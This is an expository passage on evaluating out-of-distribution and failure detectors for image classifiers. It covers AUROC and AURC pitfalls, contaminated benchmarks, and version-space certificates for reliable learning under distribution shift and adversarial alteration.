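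## If unfamiliar inputs were detected perfectly, how many errors would remain?

Wizgall and colleagues tested epistemic scores by using them to distinguish red wines from white ones, and most researchers test detectors in a similar way. They take one set of inputs from the source of the training data and another from elsewhere, compute the score for every input, and measure how well it separates the two sets, without considering the model's errors.

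### The standard test

Most papers report the AUROC and a result at one threshold, usually FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that some papers also use the name FPR95 for the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

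The two figures can differ widely. One of their simulated detectors, with an AUROC of 0.847, misses 80% of unfamiliar inputs when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the detector flags 46% of familiar ones.

The second kind of threshold also depends on which unfamiliar set the researchers use, so a paper that tests a detector on five sets may use five thresholds. A deployed system needs one threshold, and its developers have to choose it before they know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two sets perfectly, but the developers may not find it.

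Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose averaging the false alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Two simulated detectors with a perfect AUROC score 5% and 43% on this measure, because the first leaves a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores. However, rescaling the scores, for example by squaring them, changes the measure while keeping the inputs in the same order. A developer who sets the threshold at a percentile of the familiar scores would make the same decisions before and after rescaling.

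### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The AUROC also doesn't reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are, which affects how useful a detector is. Suppose a system receives 100 new-class inputs and 9,900 familiar ones. The detector flags 80% of the new-class inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96. The model errs on every new-class input and on 4% of familiar inputs, with the same 4% rate among flagged and unflagged familiar inputs.

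The detector flags 575 inputs, but only 80 of them, or 14%, are new-class inputs. The other 495 are false alarms. The 9,425 unflagged inputs consist of the 20 new-class inputs it missed, whose outputs are all wrong, and 9,405 familiar inputs, of which about 376 have wrong outputs. The error rate among unflagged outputs is therefore 396/9,425, or 4.2%, compared with 496/10,000, or 5.0%, without a detector.

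A perfect detector would flag the 100 new-class inputs and nothing else. The other 9,900 inputs would still produce 396 wrong outputs, an error rate of 4.0%, so about 80% of the original 496 errors would remain. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares of new-class inputs. The share in the last row is roughly that of the 2019 skin contest's test set.

| New-class share of inputs | Warnings that concern new-class inputs | Error rate, no detector | Error rate of unflagged outputs | Same, perfect detector |
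|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 14% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 64% | 13.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 84% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The same detector barely reduces errors in the first row but greatly reduces them in the last. A developer usually doesn't know in advance which row applies.

The example assumes that the detector flags correct and wrong outputs on familiar inputs equally often. Experiments by Krumpl and colleagues showed that this is realistic for GRAM, but it is too pessimistic for the highest probability. Suppose another score also flags 575 of the 10,000 inputs in the first row, but 300 of them have wrong outputs. The error rate among unflagged outputs would then be 196/9,425, or 2.1%, about half the rate that a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs leaves. If the scores for wrong and correct outputs each follow a bell curve, an AUROC of about 0.94 for separating the two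 is enough to achieve this.

### Simulating a perfect detector

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many errors a perfect detector would miss on real images in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They begin by distinguishing two sets of inputs. The first is the set of inputs that resemble the training data. The second, which they call the model's scope, is the set on which the model is right:

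D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the true answer. The scope changes whenever developers retrain the model, but the first set depends only on the data. Neither set contains the other, because models get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong.

The set of unfamiliar inputs is hard to define when images change gradually. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar images here is arbitrary. But it is usually clear whether the network labels a particular image correctly, though people may struggle to label the brightest ones.

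For their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues used three collections of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and the house numbers in SVHN. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new classes. Three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar test images, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. They tested two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, on each of the 27 pairs, which gave 54 tests.

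The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They measured its recall, the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. In the 18 new-class tests, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the wrong outputs. It missed more under the other two kinds of change. Its precision was 1 for new classes, because the networks cannot label them correctly, but much lower for altered images, many of which the networks still recognised.

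The brightness figures show how both problems arise. A test set might contain 1,000 original images and 1,000 images at the third brightness level, where accuracy is 55.2%. The perfect detector flags all the bright images, of which the network gets 448 wrong and 552 right. It accepts all the originals, including 63 that the network gets wrong. Its precision at finding errors is 448/1,000, or 45%, and its recall is 448/511, or 88%.

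The figure of 7% probably understates the problem for systems that rarely meet new classes. If a share u of inputs is new-class and the model errs on a share e of the rest, a perfect detector's recall is

u / (u + e(1 − u)).

The recall is 0.93 when u = 0.5 and e = 0.075, but 0.20 when u = 0.01 and e = 0.04, as in the first row of the table above. Benchmarks often contain about as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones, or more, so the unfamiliar ones account for most of the errors.

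Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, which they call monitors. Four used the highest probability or the energy, each with and without ReAct, a method that caps unusually large features before the final layer. The other two were the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its features fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. To avoid having to choose thresholds, they gave each detector that produces a score its best threshold in each test.

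The rankings changed when the detectors had to find wrong outputs instead of unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for wrong outputs, but not for unfamiliar images. ReAct's benefits were also clearer on wrong outputs. A developer who chose a detector by its results on the standard test could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

Developers usually fit a detector to all the training images, including those that the network misclassifies. A detector meant to catch wrong outputs may work better without them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these had unusual features, which made the boxes in Outside-the-Box much larger. Leaving out misclassified images raised the detector's average recall for wrong outputs from 0.75 to 0.77 and hardly changed its precision.

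### Which images count as familiar

Test results also depend on how researchers treat familiar images that the network misclassifies. The standard test counts them as images the detector should accept, although a user would want a warning about them. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the network's highest class probability with GradNorm, a score based on the gradients used to train a network. They used four unfamiliar image collections and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

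The highest probability had an FPR95 27.54 percentage points worse than GradNorm's when all of ImageNet's validation images counted as familiar, but 16.55 points better when only the correctly classified ones did. The network, the scores and the unfamiliar images were the same in both comparisons.

The reversal occurs because the highest probability is good at finding errors, and the standard test's threshold makes that count against it. A ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly a quarter of these images, so suppose it gets 76 out of 100 familiar images right and 24 wrong. A detector that accepts 95 of the 100 must accept at least 19 of the misclassified ones. Their highest probability is usually low, so the threshold has to be lenient enough to accept them, and many unfamiliar images then pass too. If the test leaves out the misclassified images, the threshold can be much stricter.

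Leaving out the misclassified images removes this effect but leaves the detector's response to them untested. Zhu, Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring the share of all inputs on which the detector either flags a correct output or accepts a wrong one. They set the threshold using correctly classified training images, not test data. Across 45 networks and eight test sets, covering new classes and input shifts, no method consistently beat the highest probability by a large margin. With one network, Swin-B, the best method was ahead by only 0.14 points, while GradNorm was 34.03 points behind.

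Many supposedly unfamiliar images are also mislabelled, because they contain familiar objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of twelve data sets used to test ImageNet models on unfamiliar inputs. They looked for objects from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including objects in the background. The table shows some of the results.

| Supposedly unfamiliar set | Images containing a familiar object |
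|---|---:|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 41.6% |
| Textures (surface patterns) | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the images just happen to contain a familiar object. Many of the "striped" images in Textures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. This may partly explain why output scores did no better than guessing on that category in 2025 experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues.

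Such images lower the measured performance of good detectors. On Species, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with familiar objects would appear to miss 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%, of the images labelled unfamiliar. These images also put stronger networks at a disadvantage. In one photograph of a flying fox (a large bat), a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which counted as a failure under the standard test. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but its low confidence counted as a success.

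When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for the highest probability and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image and removed any that showed or might have shown a familiar object. Many of the eleven detection methods they tested on it still struggled to improve consistently on the highest probability. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

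Cleaning the unfamiliar set makes the standard test more accurate, but even with a perfectly clean set, a detector still gets no credit for flagging an ordinary image that the network misclassifies.

### Measuring the errors directly

Failure detection means flagging a classifier's wrong outputs, whatever their cause. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that several research communities share this goal but rarely compare their methods with each other, because some test only on ordinary images and others only on new classes.

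A measure of failure detection needs to include the classifier's accuracy. Changing how a network is trained can make it less accurate by adding errors that are easy to detect. The AUROC for separating wrong outputs from correct ones could then rise, even though users would see more errors.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The curve shows the selective error at every possible answer rate. To draw it, one sorts the inputs from least to most uncertain, answers them one at a time, and after each answer records the error rate on the inputs answered so far.

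Of the ten images from the first section, the two with wrong outputs have scores of 0.25 and 0.90, which rank fifth and tenth from lowest to highest uncertainty. The selective error is 0 for the first four answers, rises to 1/5 after the fifth, falls to 1/9 after the ninth, and rises to 2/10 after the last. Its average over the ten steps is 0.095. A score that put both errors last would average 0.031, and random ordering would average about 0.20.

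The AURC weights confident errors heavily. Moving the error in fifth place to first would raise the average from 0.095 to about 0.30, because that error would count at every answer rate. This weighting is reasonable for a system that answers only its easiest cases. For a system that must answer at least 90% of inputs, comparing selective errors in that range is more useful.

Jaeger and colleagues compared uncertainty scores from several research communities on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subclasses (such as a new breed of a known animal) and new classes. The table shows the AURC, as a percentage, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. For the new-class tests, they left out familiar images that the network misclassified, to focus on the unfamiliar images.

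| Test images | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen subclasses | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

A lower AURC is better, but only figures in the same row are comparable, because the AURC also depends on how many images the network cannot classify correctly. The Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three new-class sets and worse everywhere else. Across all the data sets, no method from the literature beat the highest probability, or its average over several dropout runs, under a realistic range of changes. Scores designed to find unfamiliar inputs did better mainly on new classes from a very different setting.

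Earlier comparisons may have underrated the highest probability as a way to find wrong outputs. Computers often store numbers with 32 bits of precision, which rounds some very high probabilities to exactly 1 and erases the differences between them. When Jaeger and colleagues used 64 bits for their transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for finding wrong outputs rose from 0.859 to 0.949.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often made errors harder to detect. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the highest class probability separated wrong outputs from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.885. The AUROC was 0.851 when the energy score was used instead, and 0.864 when the highest class probability came from a network trained with outlier exposure. The same tendency appeared on ImageNet.

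Some methods for improving calibration had this side effect too. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. One that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every output is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which outputs to check. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 100%, can improve calibration by lowering confidence overall. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it reduced the AUROC for finding errors from 0.901 to 0.814.

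### Using two scores and two thresholds

If one score is better at finding errors on familiar inputs and another is better at finding unfamiliar inputs, a system could use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose a way to evaluate such systems in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. The system answers only if the input passes a threshold on each score. An answer counts as a success if the input is familiar and the answer is correct, and as a failure otherwise.

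Their first measure, DS-F1, uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. ("DS" stands for double scoring.) Precision here is the share of accepted outputs that are successes, and recall is the number of successes divided by the number of familiar inputs. If the system accepts A inputs, with C successes, and there are N familiar inputs in total, then

F1 = 2C / (A + N).

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Like the error rate, F1 depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In the earlier example with 1% new-class inputs, accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.955. Using the detector lowers F1 to 0.934 because the detector rejects about 475 correct outputs. With 25% new-class inputs, the detector raises F1 from 0.823 to 0.904.

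The second measure, DS-AURC, extends the risk-coverage curve. For each share of familiar inputs accepted, it uses the lowest selective error that any pair of thresholds achieves, then averages these errors over all shares. Both DS-F1 and DS-AURC are optimistic because they use the best thresholds for the test data, which a developer would not know.

Adding a second score can never worsen these measures, because one of the available thresholds accepts everything. Li, Sha and colleagues report that two scores consistently outperform one, but the measures partly guarantee this result, so the size of the gain is more informative. The table compares the highest probability alone with the best of the listed combinations on each test, using a DeiT-B transformer for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. "Near" sets contain classes similar to the familiar ones, and "far" sets contain more obviously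 different images.

| Test | AURC, highest probability alone | DS-AURC, with a second score | Second score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ImageNet, near | 24.1% | 22.6% | Mahalanobis distance |
| ImageNet, far | 9.8% | 7.7% | Mahalanobis distance |
| CIFAR-100, near | 20.3% | 19.6% | SIRC, itself a combined score |
| CIFAR-100, far | 36.8% | 31.3% | GRAM |

The relative reduction is about 21% on the far ImageNet sets but only 6% on the near sets. DS-F1 improves even less. On ImageNet, adding the best second score raises it from 0.706 to 0.707 for near sets and from 0.791 to 0.796 for far sets. At the best single threshold, the highest probability alone therefore achieves nearly the same DS-F1 as the pair.

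Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, then tested them on CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar set. F1 was 0.244 for the highest probability alone, 0.249 for ReAct alone and 0.260 for both. The best thresholds for the test data would have given 0.272, 0.303 and 0.319. With the thresholds chosen in advance, using both scores therefore raised F1 by at most 0.016 over using one, and F1 for both was 0.059 lower than with the best thresholds.

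The paper's latest results, from March 2026, use DINOv3 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows four of the combinations. SURE+, the paper's own training method, alters the training images in various ways and makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. PixMix, an older method, mixes other pictures into the training images.

| Training | Second score | Accuracy | DS-AURC, near | DS-AURC, far | DS-F1, near | DS-F1, far |
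|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | None | 86.9% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 0.754 | 0.844 |
| SURE+ | None | 88.5% | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.771 | 0.862 |
| SURE+ | ReAct | 88.5% | 14.5% | 3.2% | 0.780 | 0.871 |
| PixMix | Mahalanobis distance | 87.3% | 14.0% | 3.7% | 0.773 | 0.857 |

SURE+ with ReAct has the best result in the paper on three of the four measures, and PixMix with the Mahalanobis distance has the lowest DS-AURC on near sets. A better classifier helps more than a second score. Moving from DeiT-B to DINOv3, with standard training and only the highest probability as the score, reduces the average selective error from 24.1% to 16.8% on near sets and from 9.8% to 4.8% on far sets.

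The results on the near sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, need some caution. SSB-hard has 49,000 images, over eight times as many as NINCO, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they checked. Some apparent failures on near sets may therefore be correct recognitions, and the benefit of a second score may be larger than it appears in the table.

### Reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs separately

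Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they catch. That is a good rule when the only purpose is to block wrong outputs, but there are reasons to keep a separate test for unfamiliar inputs.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compare the best possible rules for the two tasks. For finding errors on familiar inputs, the best rule accepts an output if

max P(c | x) ≥ 1 − r,

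where P(c | x) is the true probability of class c and r is the cost of abstaining, with the cost of an error set to 1. For finding unfamiliar inputs, it accepts an input if

p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π,

where π is the share of familiar inputs. These rules can disagree completely. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1, and 10% of inputs are new-class inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10. At x = 0, the input is familiar with probability 91%, but each class is equally likely, so the first rule rejects it for any r below 0.5 and the second accepts it. At x = 6, the first rule accepts the input because one class is far more likely than the other, but the input is unfamiliar with probability 99%, and the second rule rejects it.

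Just to block wrong outputs, one could multiply the two probabilities, since an output is correct only if the input is familiar and the chosen class is right. The product is the chance of a correct output, which is 45% at x = 0 and about 1% at x = 6. A perfect estimate of it would be the best single score for this purpose, and two thresholds would be unnecessary. But the product doesn't show why an output is doubtful. A biopsy could decide between the two diagnoses for a lesion at x = 0, whereas at x = 6 the doctor should consider diseases outside the model's list, and the developers may need to collect examples and add a class.

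Jaeger and colleagues accept detecting unfamiliar inputs as a separate goal when there is no classifier whose errors could be counted. A factory, for example, may want to find unusual parts without having labels for the possible defects. Errors are also harder to use for building a detector, because a modern network often classifies nearly all its training images correctly, leaving few mistakes to learn from.

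Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be useful even when the outputs are right. Suppose a hospital installs a new camera and the share of images flagged as unfamiliar rises from 5% to 40%, while the classifier still labels most of the flagged images correctly. If the detector were judged only by how well it predicts errors, most of these flags would count as false alarms. But they would give the hospital reason to check a sample of the new images, because the error rate measured with the old camera may no longer apply.

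## When do the training data prove that an output is correct?

A hospital with a new camera wants to know which outputs it can still rely on, but the scores described so far can only rank outputs by how doubtful they are. In one setting, training data can prove that an individual output is correct by ruling out every other answer. This requires correct training labels and, as the first section explained, a known collection of rules that includes the true one.

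### Proof by elimination

The version space is the set of rules that fit every training example. The inputs on which all of these rules agree form its agreement region, and the other inputs form its disagreement region.

Suppose each input is a number, and the developer knows that the true rule is a cutoff, with inputs at or above some unknown value t positive and inputs below it negative. The training set has a negative example at 2 and a positive one at 5, so the version space contains every cutoff with 2 < t ≤ 5. All of these cutoffs label 1000 as positive, which proves that "positive" is the correct output there, although 1000 is 995 units from the nearest example. At 3, a cutoff of 2.5 gives "positive" and a cutoff of 4 gives "negative", so the data don't prove either answer, although 3 lies between the examples and is only one unit from the nearest. A score based on distance to the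 nearest example would rate the output at 3 as more certain than the output at 1000.

The proof guarantees a correct answer only if the assumption about the rule is true. Suppose the true rule is positive only from 5 to 9. It matches the training labels at 2 and 5, so the data don't show that the developer has assumed the wrong kind of rule, but the certified answer at 1000 is wrong. A negative example at 12 would reveal the problem, because no cutoff fits all three examples and the version space would be empty.

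Assuming less makes a false certificate less likely, but the data can then prove fewer outputs correct. The table shows what the same two examples prove under four assumptions.

| What the developer knows about the true rule | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 7 | x = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a cutoff | Negative | No proof | Positive | Positive |
| It is positive on a single interval | Negative | No proof | No proof | No proof |
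| Inputs at most 1 apart have the same answer | Negative | Negative | No proof | No proof |
| Nothing | No proof | No proof | No proof | No proof |

The third assumption is plausible if the inputs that occur in practice form well-separated groups. It allows a developer to certify outputs using the distance to the nearest training example, and it reverses the results for 3 and 1000. The data are the same in every row, so a developer could not use a score computed from the training inputs alone to determine which outputs can be proved correct.

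The ensembles described earlier also measure agreement, but only among a few of the rules that fit the data. If every member places its cutoff near 3.5, halfway between the examples, they all label 3 as negative, although a cutoff of 2.5 fits the data just as well and would label it positive.

### Learners that can decline to answer

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, considered programs that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its program never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training source. Together, these requirements are stricter than the average-error theorem in the first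 section, which allows wrong answers on a fraction ε of inputs.

Rivest and Sloan wanted to teach complicated rules in pieces. For example, a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent uses simpler rules, such as whether a person is under 19 or in college. For each piece, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. For later pieces, it uses only examples on which all the formulas kept for each earlier piece agree, because the value they agree on must be the true one. A learner that kept only one formula per piece could pass its mistakes on to later pieces. The lists of formulas stay manageable because each formula combines only two earlier quantities, with "and" or "or".

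In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) dropped the assumption that inputs come from a fixed source. In their KWIK framework, an adversary may choose every input. The learner must either answer to within ε of the truth or decline, and it sees the true answer only if it declines. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must make no mistakes, and the number of times it declines must be bounded.

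If the labels contain no noise, a simple KWIK learner answers whenever every rule in the version space gives the same answer. Each time it declines, the true answer eliminates at least one rule, so with |H| rules it declines at most |H| − 1 times. In one example, the learner predicts whether a fight will break out in a bar. One customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten regular customers give 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner declines at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

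In another example, the data determine the correct output for an input that nobody has observed. Each segment of a route has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A traveller has seen that segments with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) cost 3 and 1. A segment with features (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, because its features are the difference between the other two. The observations do not constrain the cost of a segment with features (0, 0, 1), but ordinary regression would return a number for both unobserved segments. Weights of (1, 1, 1) fit the observations perfectly and give the (0, 0, 1) segment a cost of 1, although its true cost is 0. This error keeps the traveller on a route that costs 13 when another costs 12.

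A learner that never guesses may decline to answer far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose there are n possible features, and a rule labels an input positive when certain features are all present. A learner that may guess can find the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner, which never guesses, may have to decline on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million refusals.

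When outputs are noisy, more data can let a learner certify their probabilities, but it doesn't make the next output less random. For example, to estimate a coin's probability of heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, a KWIK learner needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses, or 1,060 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

El-Yaniv and Wiener returned in 2010 to the case where training and test inputs come from the same source. According to *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023), El-Yaniv and Wiener characterised the best possible reliable learner, which answers throughout the agreement region and declines everywhere else. No reliable learner can answer more often, because if two surviving rules disagree about an input, either could be the true one, and any answer would be wrong under one of them.

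### Inputs that an attacker may have altered

Balcan and colleagues extend these guarantees to attackers who alter an input before the model receives it. If the output only has to be right for the input the model receives, the alteration doesn't matter and the agreement region still applies. But if someone has tampered with a photograph of a lesion, the doctor needs the diagnosis for the original photograph. A certificate must then include a limit on the size of the change.

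This limit, called the reliability radius, is the largest distance η such that all surviving rules give one and the same answer at every point less than η from z. In the cutoff example, every surviving rule labels all points between 5 and 9 as positive, so the radius at 7 is 2. If the attacker moved the input by less than 2, the original was also positive.

| Observed input | Certified output | Reliability radius |
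|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Negative | 1 |
| 3 | None | None |
| 5 | Positive | 0 |
| 7 | Positive | 2 |
| 1000 | Positive | 995 |

A radius of 0 means that the output is right for the observed input but is not guaranteed to be right if the input has been altered. Balcan and colleagues prove that no reliable learner can give a larger radius at any input.

This guarantee is stronger than certified robustness, which shows only that a model's output stays the same within some distance. A model that labels everything as positive has unlimited certified robustness but is wrong on every negative case. A model with a cutoff of 3.5 gives the same output for everything within 0.7 of 4.2, but if the true cutoff is 4.5, that output is wrong at 4.2, where the reliable learner declines to answer.

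Knowing what attackers want can extend the guarantee. Suppose "positive" means a bank approves a loan. Applicants who deserve approval have no reason to alter their details, so a rejected application in the agreement region must come from someone who deserved rejection, however large the alteration. The radius at 1 becomes unlimited, while the radius at 7 remains 2.

An attacker may also be satisfied with changing an input so that the learner declines to answer. Balcan and colleagues therefore measure how many original inputs keep a radius of at least η₂ after any change of size up to η₁. In the cutoff example, a positive original must be at least 5 + η₁ + η₂ to qualify. They also study flat boundaries through the origin in many dimensions, where inputs come from a log-concave distribution (such as the normal distribution) and the variables are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1.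 The share of inputs that keep this radius is then at least 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂), minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If both distances are only 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation, this bound is 80% minus that term.

### New sources and imperfect rules

Version-space certificates remain valid under an input shift because the proof does not depend on where the input came from. The shift changes only the share of inputs that receive a certificate. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the true cutoff is 4, and the data have eliminated every cutoff more than 0.1 away from it. The learner may have to decline between 3.9 and 4.1, a range that contains 2% of inputs from the training source. If a new source produces inputs evenly between 3 and 5, the range contains 10% of them. If the new inputs all lie between 100 and 200, it contains none. A perfect detector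 of unfamiliar inputs would flag every input between 100 and 200, although the data prove all of the outputs correct.

Balcan and colleagues measure this effect with a disagreement coefficient. For each error level r above ε, take all the rules that differ from the true one on at most a share r of training-source inputs. Find the share of new-source inputs on which any of these rules disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient Θ is the largest value of this ratio. With enough training data, the expected share of new inputs that receive a certificate is at least

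1 − Θε − δ.

In the example, Θ is 2 for the training source and 10 for inputs between 3 and 5. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 98% minus δ for the training source and 90% minus δ for inputs between 3 and 5.

A rule shift does invalidate the certificates, because the version space may no longer contain the rule that gives the right answers.

The method also has to change if no rule in the collection fits the training data perfectly. Balcan and colleagues then keep every rule with training error at most ν. Suppose the training set has negative examples at 0, 1 and 2 and positive ones at 5, 6 and 7, and the developer allows one mistake in six. The remaining cutoffs lie between 1 and 6 instead of between 2 and 5, so the learner declines on more inputs.

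The certificate can also mean only that an output agrees with every low-error rule in the collection. If the true rule is in the collection and at most one of the six labels is wrong, the true rule is one of these low-error rules, so the output is correct. But if some nevi and melanomas look identical, as in the first section's example, every low-error rule may label them all as nevi, which is wrong for the melanomas.

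### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Developers often have a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new source. Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), a framework from 2024, uses the batch to decide whether a classifier will work on that source. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines a learner that receives labelled training examples and the unlabelled inputs. The learner either rejects the new source as a whole or accepts it and returns a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error on the new source must be at most ε if the learner accepts, and the learner must accept if the new source is identical to the training source.

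For example, suppose the surviving cutoffs lie between 3.9 and 4.1, and 12 of 1,000 test inputs fall in that range. Any surviving cutoff mislabels at most those 12 inputs, or 1.2%, so the learner can accept with ε = 0.05. If 300 inputs fall in the range, the learner rejects, even if the classifier's cutoff is exactly right. Like the theorem in the first section, acceptance only guarantees a low average error rate over the test inputs.

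These conditions assume that a single rule from the known collection gives the right answers in both sources. Without that assumption, the standard guarantee adds two terms: opt, the lowest training error of any rule in the collection, and λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that any one rule achieves. If the learner accepts, the classifier's test error is at most λ + opt + ε.

Stavropoulos (2026) removes opt from the bound in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. For every rule f in the collection, the share of test inputs on which the classifier h and f disagree must be at most f's training error plus ε. Checking this requires no test labels. The test error of h is at most f's test error plus the share of test inputs on which they disagree. For the rule f that achieves λ, this sum is at most λ + ε. If the best rule errs on 5% of inputs and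 the sources are identical, λ is 10%, so the bound falls from 15% + ε to 10% + ε.

In general, nobody can estimate λ without labels from the test source. Suppose both sources produce inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10, but a rule shift has moved the correct cutoff from 4 to 6. The learner has to accept because the inputs match, yet a classifier with the old cutoff is wrong on 20% of test inputs. The lowest combined error of any cutoff is 20%, so λ is 0.2 and the guarantee holds, but the user cannot tell whether λ is 0.2 or 0.

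Counting inputs in a range works for cutoffs on a line. With many variables, computing how much the surviving rules can disagree on the test inputs may take exponential time, even for halfspaces, which classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it is on. Faster algorithms instead multiply a few input variables together, average the product over the training inputs and over the test inputs, and reject if the two averages differ too much. They do this both with and without weighting each input by the classifier's output. The method works if every rule in the collection lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average over the training source.

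The running time still grows quickly as the allowed error ε shrinks. For halfspaces with d normally distributed training variables, Stavropoulos gives an algorithm that takes roughly d^(1/ε²) steps. He also proves that, under his stronger condition, any algorithm in a broad class that includes gradient descent needs at least about d^(1/ε) steps. For 100 variables and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 10²⁰ steps, ignoring constants.

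### Rejecting inputs one at a time

Rejecting a whole batch discards any familiar inputs in it. In PQ learning, a framework from 2020, the learner returns a classifier and a selector that accepts or rejects each input individually. The selector may reject at most a share ε of inputs from the training source, and at most a share ε of test inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. The second limit applies to all test inputs, so the selective error, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, can be higher than ε. If ε is 2% and the selector accepts only 10% of test inputs, up to one in five accepted outputs can be wrong.

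Klivans and colleagues prove that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard if the developer assumes nothing about the training source. Earlier work had already shown that a PQ learner is easy to convert into a TDS learner. To convert a TDS learner into a PQ learner, they run the TDS learner, and if it accepts, the selector accepts every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a sample of m test inputs from a sample of training inputs. Replacing the inputs of one sample with those of the other, one at a time, then gives a way to tell whether a single input is a test input or a training input that beats guessing by about 1/m.

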